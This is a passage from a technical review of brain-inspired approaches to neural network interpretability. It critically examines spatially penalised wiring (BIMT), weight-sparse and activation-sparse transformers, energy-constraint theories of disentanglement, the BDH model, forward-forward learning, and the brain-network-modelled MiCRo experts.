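The results were harder to interpret when the task had more structure. The 24 ways to rearrange four objects form the permutation group S₄. A network received two of these rearrangements and had to work out the result of doing one after the other. After training, only nine of the units that encode the rearrangements were active. Each rearrangement can also be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, so the number of active units seemed to match the theory. One unit had a clear meaning, since it was positive for even rearrangements and negative for odd ones. But Liu and colleagues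 found that the nine units, which the diagram had correctly shown to be the ones that mattered, were not a linear recoding of the nine matrix entries. The best fit left a normalised squared error of 0.56, where 0 would be a perfect match, and 100 different starting points gave the same value.

Another network learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock with 59 hours. Its diagram had three visible modules, and it was 100% accurate. When Liu and colleagues removed one module, accuracy fell to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. It seems more likely that each module supplies part of the evidence and the network needs all three than that the modules work by majority vote, as the paper suggests. The voting comparison is loose because losing one of three voters who were usually right wouldn't do much harm. The drop in accuracy confirms that the modules matter,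 but the wiring argument requires each module to do one job that a person could name, and here all three do the same job together.

The wiring also varied between training runs. When Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, the modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections near the output were quite different. A diagram of one network may therefore not match a retrained copy in detail.

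BIMT also works on transformers, at least very small ones. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to infer a multiplier from one worked example and apply it to a new number. The diagram made it obvious which units were active, but a reader would still have to work out how they encoded the multiplier. Several units were correlated with it, but none determined it alone, and some pairs encoded it non-linearly.

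Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as "no or modest". That is fair for their classification results. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three tasks and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although this still means a third more errors. The error grew more, in relative terms, on the formulas. It rose about elevenfold on the square-root formula, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, and almost eightfold on the sums of squares. These errors are still small, so whether the loss is modest depends on how much precision the user needs.

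These 2023 experiments all used toy tasks. Each ran in at most two hours on a laptop-class processor, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger problems.

### Does distance add anything to sparsity?

A sparse network is easier to draw than a dense one, whether or not training penalises long connections. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of the distance penalty, Liu and colleagues trained five versions of a network that computes x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 regularisation alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. Adding the distance penalty and neuron swapping gave two parallel modules, with a lower test error than L1 alone and a slightly higher one than no penalty. Liu and colleagues judged the readability of the diagrams by eye.

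They also removed the smallest weights from each network, a few at a time, and tracked how the error grew. Networks trained with a distance penalty could lose the most weights before reaching a given error, with or without swapping. This suggests that the penalty made the network itself simpler, while swapping mostly made its diagram neater.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compared the same five training methods using a program that searches for circuits. The networks classified MNIST digits, and one of the target behaviours was detecting circles. The program ran the network on an 8, which has closed circles, and on a 3, a similar digit without them. It then copied one unit's activation from the first run into the second. If this moved the output towards the output for the 8, the program counted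 the unit as important for detecting circles. The most important units in each layer made up the circuit. Nainani measured the mismatch between the circuit's output scores and those of the whole network, so lower is better.

| Training method | Mismatch, circles | Mismatch, straight lines | Connections absent from the circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |
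| L1 alone | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement in mismatch came from L1 regularisation, which has nothing to do with brains. BIMT did better than L1 alone on circles, but the two were nearly equal on straight lines. BIMT's clearest advantage was a circle circuit with about a third as many connections as L1's. The search took almost the same time for both, 93.8 seconds against 94.3 for circles. Swapping increased the memory needed for training by almost half.

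Nainani concludes that BIMT significantly improves circuit discovery, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The first is that he trained only one network with each method. The margins in the table come from resampling the test images, so they don't include the variation between training runs, which Liu and colleagues found can be large. The table gives a rough idea of how large. Swapping doesn't change what a network computes, and L1 regularisation ignores position, so "L1 alone" and "L1 and swapping" should give nearly equivalent networks. But their mismatches differ by 0.3 to 0.4, in opposite directions on the two tasks.

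The other reason is that the methods may have penalized connections by different amounts. With the dimensions Liu and colleagues used for MNIST, two randomly chosen units are on average at least 0.67 apart horizontally, and the gap between layers is 0.5. The average connection is therefore at least about 1.17 long, compared with 0.5 if horizontal distance doesn't count. Unless the experimenter raises λ to compensate, the average penalty on a connection is less than half as large with L1 alone, so the circuits would be less sparse even if locality had no special benefit.

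Distance might plausibly help anyway by making the penalty unequal across connections. Under L1 regularisation, one connection with weight 0.8 incurs the same penalty as two with weight 0.4, so the penalty doesn't favour concentrating a job in one unit over sharing it between two. If one of the connections is shorter, concentrating the job there reduces the penalty. But this explanation only requires unequal penalties. If an experimenter assigned the same set of lengths to connections at random, the network might become just as sparse, though its diagram would be a mess. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Nainani tried this control, so their results don't show that a brain-like layout of penalties matters.

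### Transformers with sparse wiring and no layout

Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers show that small, readable circuits don't require a spatial layout. Their units have no positions, and training doesn't penalize any connection more than another. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the program reduces the number of weights it keeps over roughly the first half of training.

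The resulting circuits can be followed step by step. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, an early layer has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark. Another neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model writes. Its four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit just by following connections, without knowing which task to look for.

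They are less hopeful about the circuit that counts brackets. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. Tracing it without examples of the task would probably be difficult. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. So even when about 99.9% of the weights are zero, circuits quickly become harder to read as the task gets more complicated.

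If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions of the next token worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, so widening the model can recover some of the lost ability. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for dense multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

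Leo Gao, writing online about *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the method a very straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse, but says it comes "at a terrible cost". He and his colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable AI systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists both the cost and the difficulty of keeping larger models readable as open problems.

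A sparse model might help people understand a dense one instead of replacing it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. This approach is preliminary, but it would let people study a conventional network without giving up its performance.

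Researchers may not always need to train a model in a special way to trace circuits through its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the feed-forward neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly through these neurons. This somewhat weakens the case for an expensive architecture.

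A spatial layout might still help people find their way around a network with billions of weights, where a list of connections would be useless. But nobody has yet shown that it does, and the largest readable circuits so far come from networks without one.

### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit helps only if the model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse transformers on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks.

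Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this rule, but the search still found a set of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but the result means that the search can also find the wrong circuit for a task the model has learned.

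This happened with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The examples used in the search always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could get them right by looking at the first name, or by looking at the second and choosing the opposite gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of the circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Even a careful reader of one of these circuits could have confidently but wrongly predicted that the model would fail on those sentences too.

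Drori blames the search method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activation. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it produced circuits of around 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she", which is a lot to read for such a simple task. Researchers are now examining these choices more systematically. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), for example, describes a comparison across five levels of sparsity, with three training runs at each.

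The best way to check a circuit is to use it to predict something new and then test the prediction on the whole model. Gao and colleagues did this for bracket counting. They correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with two brackets.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits and examined individual weights. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule in code for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, the rule had to satisfy three conditions:

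- Restoring the weight only where the rule applies had to repair at least 75% of the damage.
- Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply could repair at most 25%.
- The rule could not apply to more than half of the text.

They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted a weight only if its average score reliably passed. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights passed. Drori's sparse and dense models can be compared more directly because they have the same architecture and training text. In the sparse version 9.6% passed, and in the dense version 1.5% did. In Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model, only 0.4% passed. On the text used to write the rules, 13.2% of the weights in Drori's dense model had seemed to pass, compared with the 1.5% on fresh samples.

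This is good evidence that connection sparsity makes the remaining weights easier to describe, because it doesn't depend on the search that Drori criticised. But most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. The rules also only describe when a weight matters, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim distinguish from explaining what it computes. Some descriptions may have failed because the rules could describe a few neighbouring words but not the meaning of a passage.

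### Visible modules and simpler decisions

The wiring argument also holds only if the groups of units that people see on a diagram match what the network does. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether they match in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights after training, then retrained the model to recover some of its accuracy. To measure modularity, Zhang used an algorithm to divide the units into groups and compared the connection strength between groups with that in copies of the network whose weights had been shuffled. The modularity score rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed.

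The pruned models' decisions were no simpler than the original model's. For each of 100 kinds of object, such as the American alligator, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about it. This circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original model, and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the four main pruned models. The circuits for different objects also overlapped as much as they had before pruning. To check that the circuits were real, Zhang restored some of the removed weights. Restoring weights inside an object's own circuit recovered most of the model's lost ability to recognize that object, much more than restoring the same number elsewhere.

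Zhang's results also show that the measured size of a circuit depends on what is counted. The pruned circuits looked about three and nine times smaller when measured in connections, but only because pruning had removed connections everywhere. Nainani's sparsity figures and the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues report are also based on connections, so both probably overstate how much simpler the circuits are. The reductions aren't entirely an artefact of counting connections, though, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks.

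These results could differ because the weights were removed at different stages. Zhang removed them from a model that had already learned its solution, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their model under a sparsity constraint and made it much sparser. BIMT also applies its penalty during training, so Zhang's finding doesn't refute it. But Zhang cites two earlier results that are closer to BIMT. Image networks trained to form clusters had smaller circuits, but their clusters were no more specialised for particular kinds of object. In toy networks with built-in modules, the modules specialised only when there were almost no connections between them.

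Another approach to making structure visible is a topographic model, which places its units on a sheet and adds a training penalty that makes neighbours similar in either their weights or their activity. Unlike BIMT, which groups units that exchange signals, this penalty groups units that respond to similar things. In the visual cortex, too, neighbouring neurons tend to prefer edges at similar angles, and cells that respond strongly to faces are clustered in patches. Three examples from 2025 are the vision model All-TNN, the language model TopoLM, and TopoNets, a family that includes both kinds. All-TNN develops smooth maps of edge angles and patches for categories of object, and TopoLM develops clusters that prefer particular kinds of language.

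Such a map is useful because it gives people only a few places to look. If a patch seems to respond to faces, an experimenter can ablate the whole patch at once, which is easier than testing thousands of scattered units one by one.

But the map doesn't show how the patch recognises a face. The penalty also doesn't push each unit towards a single meaning. Suppose a unit and its neighbours all respond to both faces and clocks. This fully satisfies the penalty, and the map will show a smooth patch. An observer who tested only faces would label it a face patch and wouldn't expect switching it off to affect clock recognition too. Making neighbours alike may even increase the number of units in a circuit, because several of them will carry nearly the same signal. A topographic map can therefore be easy to read while the computation inside each region is as hard to follow as in a conventional network.

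## Do sparse activity and local learning give neurons a single meaning?

A brain saves energy by keeping its wires short and most of its neurons quiet. According to the activity argument, a network forced to keep its firing low will develop units that each represent one recognisable concept. The mixed neurons of the prefrontal cortex show that this doesn't always happen. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) worked out when it should. They started from two facts about neurons: a cell can't fire at a negative rate, and both firing and strong connections use energy. They built only these constraints into ordinary artificial networks.

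### How an energy cost can separate two variables

Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot in a square picture. The horizontal position x and the vertical position y each run from −1 to 1, and every position is equally likely. One unit could track x and another y, or the two could track the diagonals, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Either pair locates the dot, but each diagonal unit mixes the two variables.

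Since activity can't be negative, both codes need an offset. The lowest value of x is −1, so a unit that tracks x needs an activity of x + 1. Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average of the squared activity. The average of x² is 1/3, so this unit uses 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the pair of separate units uses 8/3. A diagonal unit needs a larger offset, because (x + y)/√2 falls to −√2 when the dot is in the bottom left corner. With an offset of √2, each diagonal unit uses 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, so the diagonal pair uses 14/3, much more than the separate pair.

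The same reasoning works for any amount of mixing. If a unit's activity is m₁x + m₂y plus an offset, the smallest safe offset is |m₁| + |m₂|. Its square is

m₁² + m₂² + 2|m₁||m₂|

and the last term is the extra cost of mixing, which disappears only if the unit ignores one of the variables. Whittington and colleagues prove this for any number of independent variables with the same variance and the same symmetrical range. They hold the total variance of the units fixed, since otherwise the cheapest code would be silence. They also prove a version in which the network never receives the variables themselves, only mixtures of them that it has to reproduce.

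In simulations, they mixed six independent variables and trained networks with one hidden layer on the mixtures. The hidden units separated the variables when the network had non-negative activity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. Removing any one of the three produced units that mixed variables. When they distorted the inputs by cubing them, a deeper network separated the variables only in its later layers, because the early layers had to undo the distortion. So even when the theory works, some layers may still have units without a single meaning.

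### Which combinations occur in training

The result changes if the dot never appears near a corner, so that |x| + |y| is never more than 1. The separate units still need an offset of 1, because x and y can each reach −1. But (x + y)/√2 now never falls below −0.71, so the diagonal units need a much smaller offset than before.

| Where the dot can appear | Separate units: offset | Separate units: total energy | Diagonal units: offset | Diagonal units: total energy |
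|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the square | 1 | 2.67 | 1.41 | 4.67 |
| Never near the corners | 1 | 2.33 | 0.71 | 1.33 |

With the corners missing, the mixed code uses less energy. In a sense its units still have one meaning each, because positions along the two diagonals now vary independently. But no unit represents horizontal position alone. The energy penalty favours units that match the structure of the training data, and people may not have words for that structure.

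Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive the exact condition under which separate units use the least energy, for a code that is a weighted sum of the variables. For the dot, the condition depends on the tightest outline without dents around all the positions that occur. Separate units use the least energy if this outline encloses a circle of radius 1 around the centre of the picture. The full square meets this condition, but the diamond left after removing the corners doesn't. In the full square, |x| + |y| can reach 2. The corners can be trimmed until its maximum is about 1.41 before mixing uses less energy.

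The condition depends mostly on which extreme values of the variables occur together. If every combination of extremes occurs, the best code is separate, even if the variables are strongly correlated and some combinations are rare. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point switched the best code from separate to mixed. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the variables did not predict which datasets would give separate units.

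The paper reports a similar pattern in non-linear networks, which its proof doesn't cover. In one task, a network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places it occupied within that region. The hidden units separated the two answers only when the network had the biological constraints. Removing the extreme combinations of region and place from the training data made the units increasingly mix the two answers, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not, even though it changed the data more drastically.

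If two concepts share a unit because some combination never occurs in the training data, designers may be able to separate them by adding examples of that combination, without using a brain-like architecture.

The missing combinations also matter for prediction. Suppose a network has learned the diagonal code from a dot that avoids the corners, and the dot then appears at (−1, −1). The first diagonal unit would have an activity of −1.41 + 0.71 = −0.70, but a ReLU sets negative values to 0. Decoding the two units would therefore place the dot at (−0.5, −0.5), halfway between the centre and its real position. Separate units for x and y, with offsets of 1, would have given the correct position. A person who knew the code and the range of the training data could predict this error without testing a corner.

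The theory may also explain why grid cells, which track an animal's location, shift their firing towards rewarded places in some recordings but not in others. Whittington and colleagues trained a model with objects whose positions changed between environments, and it developed separate units for location and for objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location units shifted their firing towards them. So whether a neuron in a brain has one meaning may depend partly on the task the experimenter chose.

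### Sparse activity is a different constraint

In the theory so far, units separate because their activity can't be negative, which doesn't require most of them to be silent. Whittington and colleagues tested sparsity on its own by penalising the sum of the units' absolute activities, and the variables stayed mixed. The dot example shows why. If activity can go negative, units need no offset, and the average sum is 1 for separate units and 0.94 for diagonal ones, which slightly favours mixing. If activity can't be negative, the offsets raise the sums to 2 and 2.83, which favours separate units. Making the weights sparse didn't separate the variables either.

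Sparsity did work for categories, only one of which is present at a time. A network trained to reproduce six categories developed units for single categories when the sparsity penalty was included. Many concepts in text are more like these categories than like the position of a dot, because each is absent from most sentences. A typical sentence doesn't mention a currency, a legal term or a species of bird. The case for sparse activity is therefore stronger for language than the negative result suggests.

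The energy theory also has gaps that matter for current AI systems, because its proofs cover only units whose activity is a weighted sum plus an offset. A pair of ReLU units can avoid the offset. One has activity x when x is positive, the other has activity −x when x is negative, and each is otherwise at zero. In a corrected version of their paper, Whittington and colleagues show that four such units tracking the diagonals can locate the dot with an energy of 2/3. The best weighted-sum code needs 4/3 when the connections that read it are equally strong. (This is lower than the earlier 8/3 because stronger connections let the units fire less.) But four ReLU units that track x and y also need 2/3, so energy use is no reason to prefer separate units here. For networks that can use such codes, the evidence for the theory comes from the simulations rather than the theorem.

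The proofs also assume at least as many units as variables. That excludes superposition, which is probably the normal situation in a language model. To apply the theory, a designer therefore has to make the network much wider and then prevent the extra units from representing new mixtures of variables.

Imposing these two constraints requires little biological detail. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU units and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, are common in machine learning and resemble the constraints. Conventional training usually lacks a direct penalty on activity, but adding one is a small change.

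### A synapse for currencies

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) describes BDH, a language model that copies more of the brain. Its units have positive activity, and few are active at once. Its working memory also follows a local rule. A transformer remembers a text by keeping keys and values for the earlier tokens, whereas BDH stores what it has read in the strengths of the connections between its units, which the paper calls synapses.

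These synapses change by Hebbian learning while the model reads. If unit i fires in one layer and unit j then fires in the next, the synapse from i to j strengthens, so i will activate j more strongly when i fires again later in the text. But the Hebbian rule applies only to the working memory. Backpropagation sets the weights that hold the model's general knowledge of language, and they stay fixed while it reads. BDH therefore doesn't show what happens when a network acquires its knowledge through a local rule.

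Kosowski and colleagues trained a BDH model on translated debates from the European Parliament and searched for synapses whose strength separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. The version that runs efficiently on AI chips stores its memory in a compressed form, so they first recalculated the strength of individual synapses from the units' activity. One synapse grew stronger when the text mentioned a currency, and another when it mentioned a country. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", which suggests that it tracks the concept rather than a particular word.

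To confirm this, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. That gives 2,500 ways to pair a currency sentence with a contrast sentence. The Mann–Whitney U statistic, which counts the pairs in which the currency sentence had the higher synapse value, was 2,368, or about 95%. (The paper also gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86. A U of 2,368 would make it 0.89, but the difference hardly matters.)

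This is good evidence that the synapse tracks something close to currencies, but much weaker evidence about BDH as a whole, because the synapse was found by searching. In one of the BDH models that Kosowski and colleagues describe, a single attention head has 8,192 units, which allows about 67 million synapses. Finding a few clear ones among so many doesn't show what a typical one is like. Kosowski and colleagues also work for Pathway, which develops BDH, so they have an interest in a favourable result.

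The sentences also don't establish what the synapse responds to. Sentences about currencies tend to mention prices, banks and trade, so a synapse for economics in general could pass the test. The synapse could also be polysemantic, with a second meaning that might easily not appear in 50 sentences about politics. The test shows only a correlation. To find out whether the model relies on the synapse, an experimenter would have to remove it and see whether the model gets worse at handling currencies and nothing else.

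Synapses may also have a single meaning even when the units they connect have several, because a synapse grows only when both of its units fire. Suppose unit i responds to currencies and fishing, and unit j responds to currencies and the weather. Only currencies make both units fire, so the synapse between them seems to have one meaning. A researcher could get the same effect in a conventional network by multiplying the activities of two units. But a network has far more pairs of units than units, so a complete description in terms of pairs would be enormous.

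Kosowski and colleagues tried a more practical test of whether BDH keeps concepts apart. They trained one model to translate between English and Spanish, made two copies, and trained one copy further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then merged the copies by putting their units side by side and averaging the few weights that couldn't be joined that way. Without more training, the merged model translated into English nearly as well as the two copies. Its loss for French into English was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the French copy. From English, it produced a mix of Spanish, French and Portuguese, and its loss for English into French was 0.77, compared with 0.31 for the French copy. So the two sets of units were separate enough to work together when the output was in English, but not to keep three similar languages apart.

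Kosowski and colleagues attribute the selectivity of the synapses to the sparse activity of the units. In a small BDH model given a random word repeated eight times, between 4.0% and 7.5% of the units in one layer were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% once it became predictable. If sparse activity explains the selectivity, the Hebbian memory may be unnecessary for readability, and a transformer with sparse activity should have readable units too.

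### Sparse activity in an ordinary transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a model in *Sparse Transformer*. It is a five-layer transformer trained by backpropagation on short children's stories. The main change is that, for every token, each feed-forward step keeps the eight highest of its 8,192 activations and sets the others to zero, which leaves about 0.1% of the units active. The model has no Hebbian memory, spikes or imposed regions, so it is a useful control for BDH.

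To measure how readable the units were, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 of them at random. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, described each unit from the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to try to sort 20 new passages into the ten where the unit fired and the ten where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, while a dense transformer with the same loss on held-out text scored 0.605.

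The sparse model was eight times as wide as that dense model, so the extra width could have explained the difference. But a dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so widening the network helps a little at most, and most of the gain comes from limiting how many units can be active. Sampling units at random improves on the BDH test because it shows what a reader would typically find. But Korznikov and colleagues used the same random starting point for all their models, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

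The score may also overstate how interpretable sparse units are. In Korznikov's earlier tests, partly random sparse autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones. The passages that most activate a rarely firing unit tend to be similar, and they usually look quite different from random passages in which it is silent. So part of the gain could come from how rarely the units fire, whether or not they do anything useful for the model.

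Korznikov and colleagues therefore also looked for circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven units reproduced 95% of that probability when every other feed-forward unit was set to zero. Some responded to words such as "for" and "something", one group represented the character and his hunger, and units in later layers promoted "eat". When the researchers pushed the hunger unit strongly in the opposite direction, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This intervention is better evidence than a description of the unit, because it shows that the unit affects the output as its label suggests.

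They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 14 of them, 50 units or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. The circuits are small partly because only 40 feed-forward units can be active at any one token across the five layers. Each circuit also explains only one prediction. Drori found that a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer can work on the examples used to find it and fail on others, and a search on one prompt provides even less evidence against this. In the "eat" example, removing the 11 units still left about a fifth of the original probability, so other units could partly support the same prediction.

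Korznikov and colleagues also trained a narrower, dense layer to imitate the feed-forward computation of the sparse model. Each unit of the dense layer came to carry a mixture of about 150 of the sparse units. The computation was meant to be the same, so the mixing came from fitting it into fewer units. This fits the superposition account well and suggests that a designer who wants units with single meanings has to provide enough units as well as limit how many are active.

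Weaker forms of sparsity have been less successful. Korznikov and colleagues note that SoLU, an activation function that only discourages units from being active together, can hide a unit's extra meanings without removing them. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many blocks of units, but the units inside the active blocks remain polysemantic.

People can also use the sparse model to test the tools they apply to conventional networks. Its feed-forward output is always a sum of eight known vectors, one from each active unit, which is the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find. Korznikov and colleagues gave an autoencoder the right number of features and the right level of sparsity. For each true vector, they measured its cosine similarity to the closest learned vector, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.465, compared with 0.709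 for a transcoder, which learns to imitate the whole step from input to output. Building sparse units into a model therefore gives people information that these tools recover only partly afterwards.

The children's stories use simple language, and the model is tiny. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models with sparse activity at 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward step, their ParityTransformer has to express its activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature's direction is calculated from the binary digits of its index number rather than learned, in a way that keeps different features nearly perpendicular. Although this design is very unlike a brain, Mack and colleagues report that its features did as well as or better than those of a sparse autoencoder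 on a dense transformer, on measures that include steering the model's output and making precise changes to what it represents.

The ParityTransformer also gives some support to the theory about negative activity. Its features can be positive or negative, and Mack and colleagues found that the two signs of one feature usually stand for unrelated concepts, so they had to count each feature as two before interpreting it. Limiting the number of active features did not prevent this double meaning, but a rule against negative values would have.

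Sparse activity makes models less efficient, although the loss of efficiency seems to be smaller than with sparse weights. Mack and colleagues estimate that the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability, and they compare this with an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse transformers. In the smaller models of Korznikov and colleagues, reducing the number of active units from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. But making a model too wide and too sparse wasted units, and in the most extreme version 22.9% of them almost never fired.

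### Learning without a backward pass

Local learning might help for a different reason. Backpropagation adjusts every unit to suit the final output, so a unit can come to represent any mixture that is useful to later layers. A unit that learns only from nearby signals might come to represent something simpler. The earlier evidence doesn't consistently support this. Whittington and colleagues cite local rules that combine Hebbian learning with its opposite and separate independent variables in simple networks. But Lindsay and colleagues used rewiring inspired by Hebbian learning to reproduce the mixed neurons of the monkey prefrontal cortex. Whittington and colleagues also got separate units with backpropagation, so the learning rule seems to matter less than the constraints under which it works.

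Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that a local learning rule can give neurons a single meaning, in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses positive examples, which the network should accept, and the other uses negative examples, which it should reject. Each layer's score is the average of its squared activities. The layer adjusts its weights to raise this score for positive examples and lower it for negative ones, without an error signal from any other layer.

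Tang and colleagues applied a version of this rule to CLIP, a conventional network that represents images and text. They added three layers on top of CLIP's image representations and divided the units into groups, one for each broad category of image. A positive example combined two images from the same category, and a negative example combined images from different categories. In the first layer, they found units that responded to specific objects, such as eggnog. A unit in the second layer responded to chains, knots, padlocks and necklaces, which all fasten or link things, and one in the third responded to water in the background.

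They then used language models to score 430 units. For each unit, GPT-5.4-mini captioned the 20 images that activated it most and wrote one sentence explaining what they had in common. GPT-5.4-mini judged that the explanations fitted 82.9% of the captions, and a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, put the figure at 82.4%.

These figures look similar to the Sparse Transformer's 0.866 but are much easier to achieve. Tang and colleagues scored only units whose top images were similar to each other. They also tested each explanation on the images used to write it and included no images on which the unit was inactive. An explanation as vague as "an object indoors" could therefore score well. A unit could also respond more weakly to several other things, and the test would not detect it.

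The design also makes it hard to credit the local rule. Each group of units learns from only one category, so the labels separate many unrelated concepts before learning begins. One of the two image collections has about 300 categories, so each of its training images activates at most about one unit in 300. This grouping has much the same effect as a sparsity penalty, although Tang and colleagues added no such penalty and say they imposed no sparsity. To find out what the forward-forward rule contributes, someone would have to train the same groups by backpropagation and score random units from both versions.

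CLIP itself learned by backpropagation, so the new layers sorted information that a conventional network had already extracted. Tang and colleagues also trained image classifiers from scratch with their rule, but the scores for single meanings come from the layers they added to CLIP.

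## Do modules modelled on human brain networks make a language model traceable?

A penalty on long connections can produce visible groups of units, but the designer doesn't decide what each group will do. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, decided this in advance. Their language model, MiCRo, copies only the brain's large-scale organisation. Its units are ordinary, it learns by backpropagation, and it has no wiring cost. Each of its layers has four parts, called experts, and each expert corresponds to a well-studied network in the human brain:

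- The language expert corresponds to the language network, mostly in the left half of the brain, which responds to sentences but very little to arithmetic or music.
- The logic expert corresponds to the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as tasks of many kinds get harder.
- The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network, which people use to work out what others believe and intend.
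- The world expert corresponds to the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine, and which combines information over long stretches of time.

The match is loosest for the world expert, whose training examples included chemistry questions and spatial puzzles. If the design works, a person could trace an answer by listing the experts that helped produce it.

### How the experts get their jobs

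MiCRo starts as a conventional transformer already trained on a large amount of text. AlKhamissi and colleagues made four copies of every layer, including its attention and feed-forward steps, so the four experts began identical. They also gave each layer a router, a small network that takes a token's current list of numbers and sends the token to one expert. They then trained the model in three stages.

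They began with 3,055 questions about mathematics, logic, social situations and general knowledge, each with a step-by-step answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each phrase in the answers to one of the four experts, and each expert learned to predict the next token in the phrases assigned to it. In the second stage, the researchers froze the experts and trained only the routers on the same examples. The experts now had different strengths, so a router could lower the loss by learning which expert suited which token.

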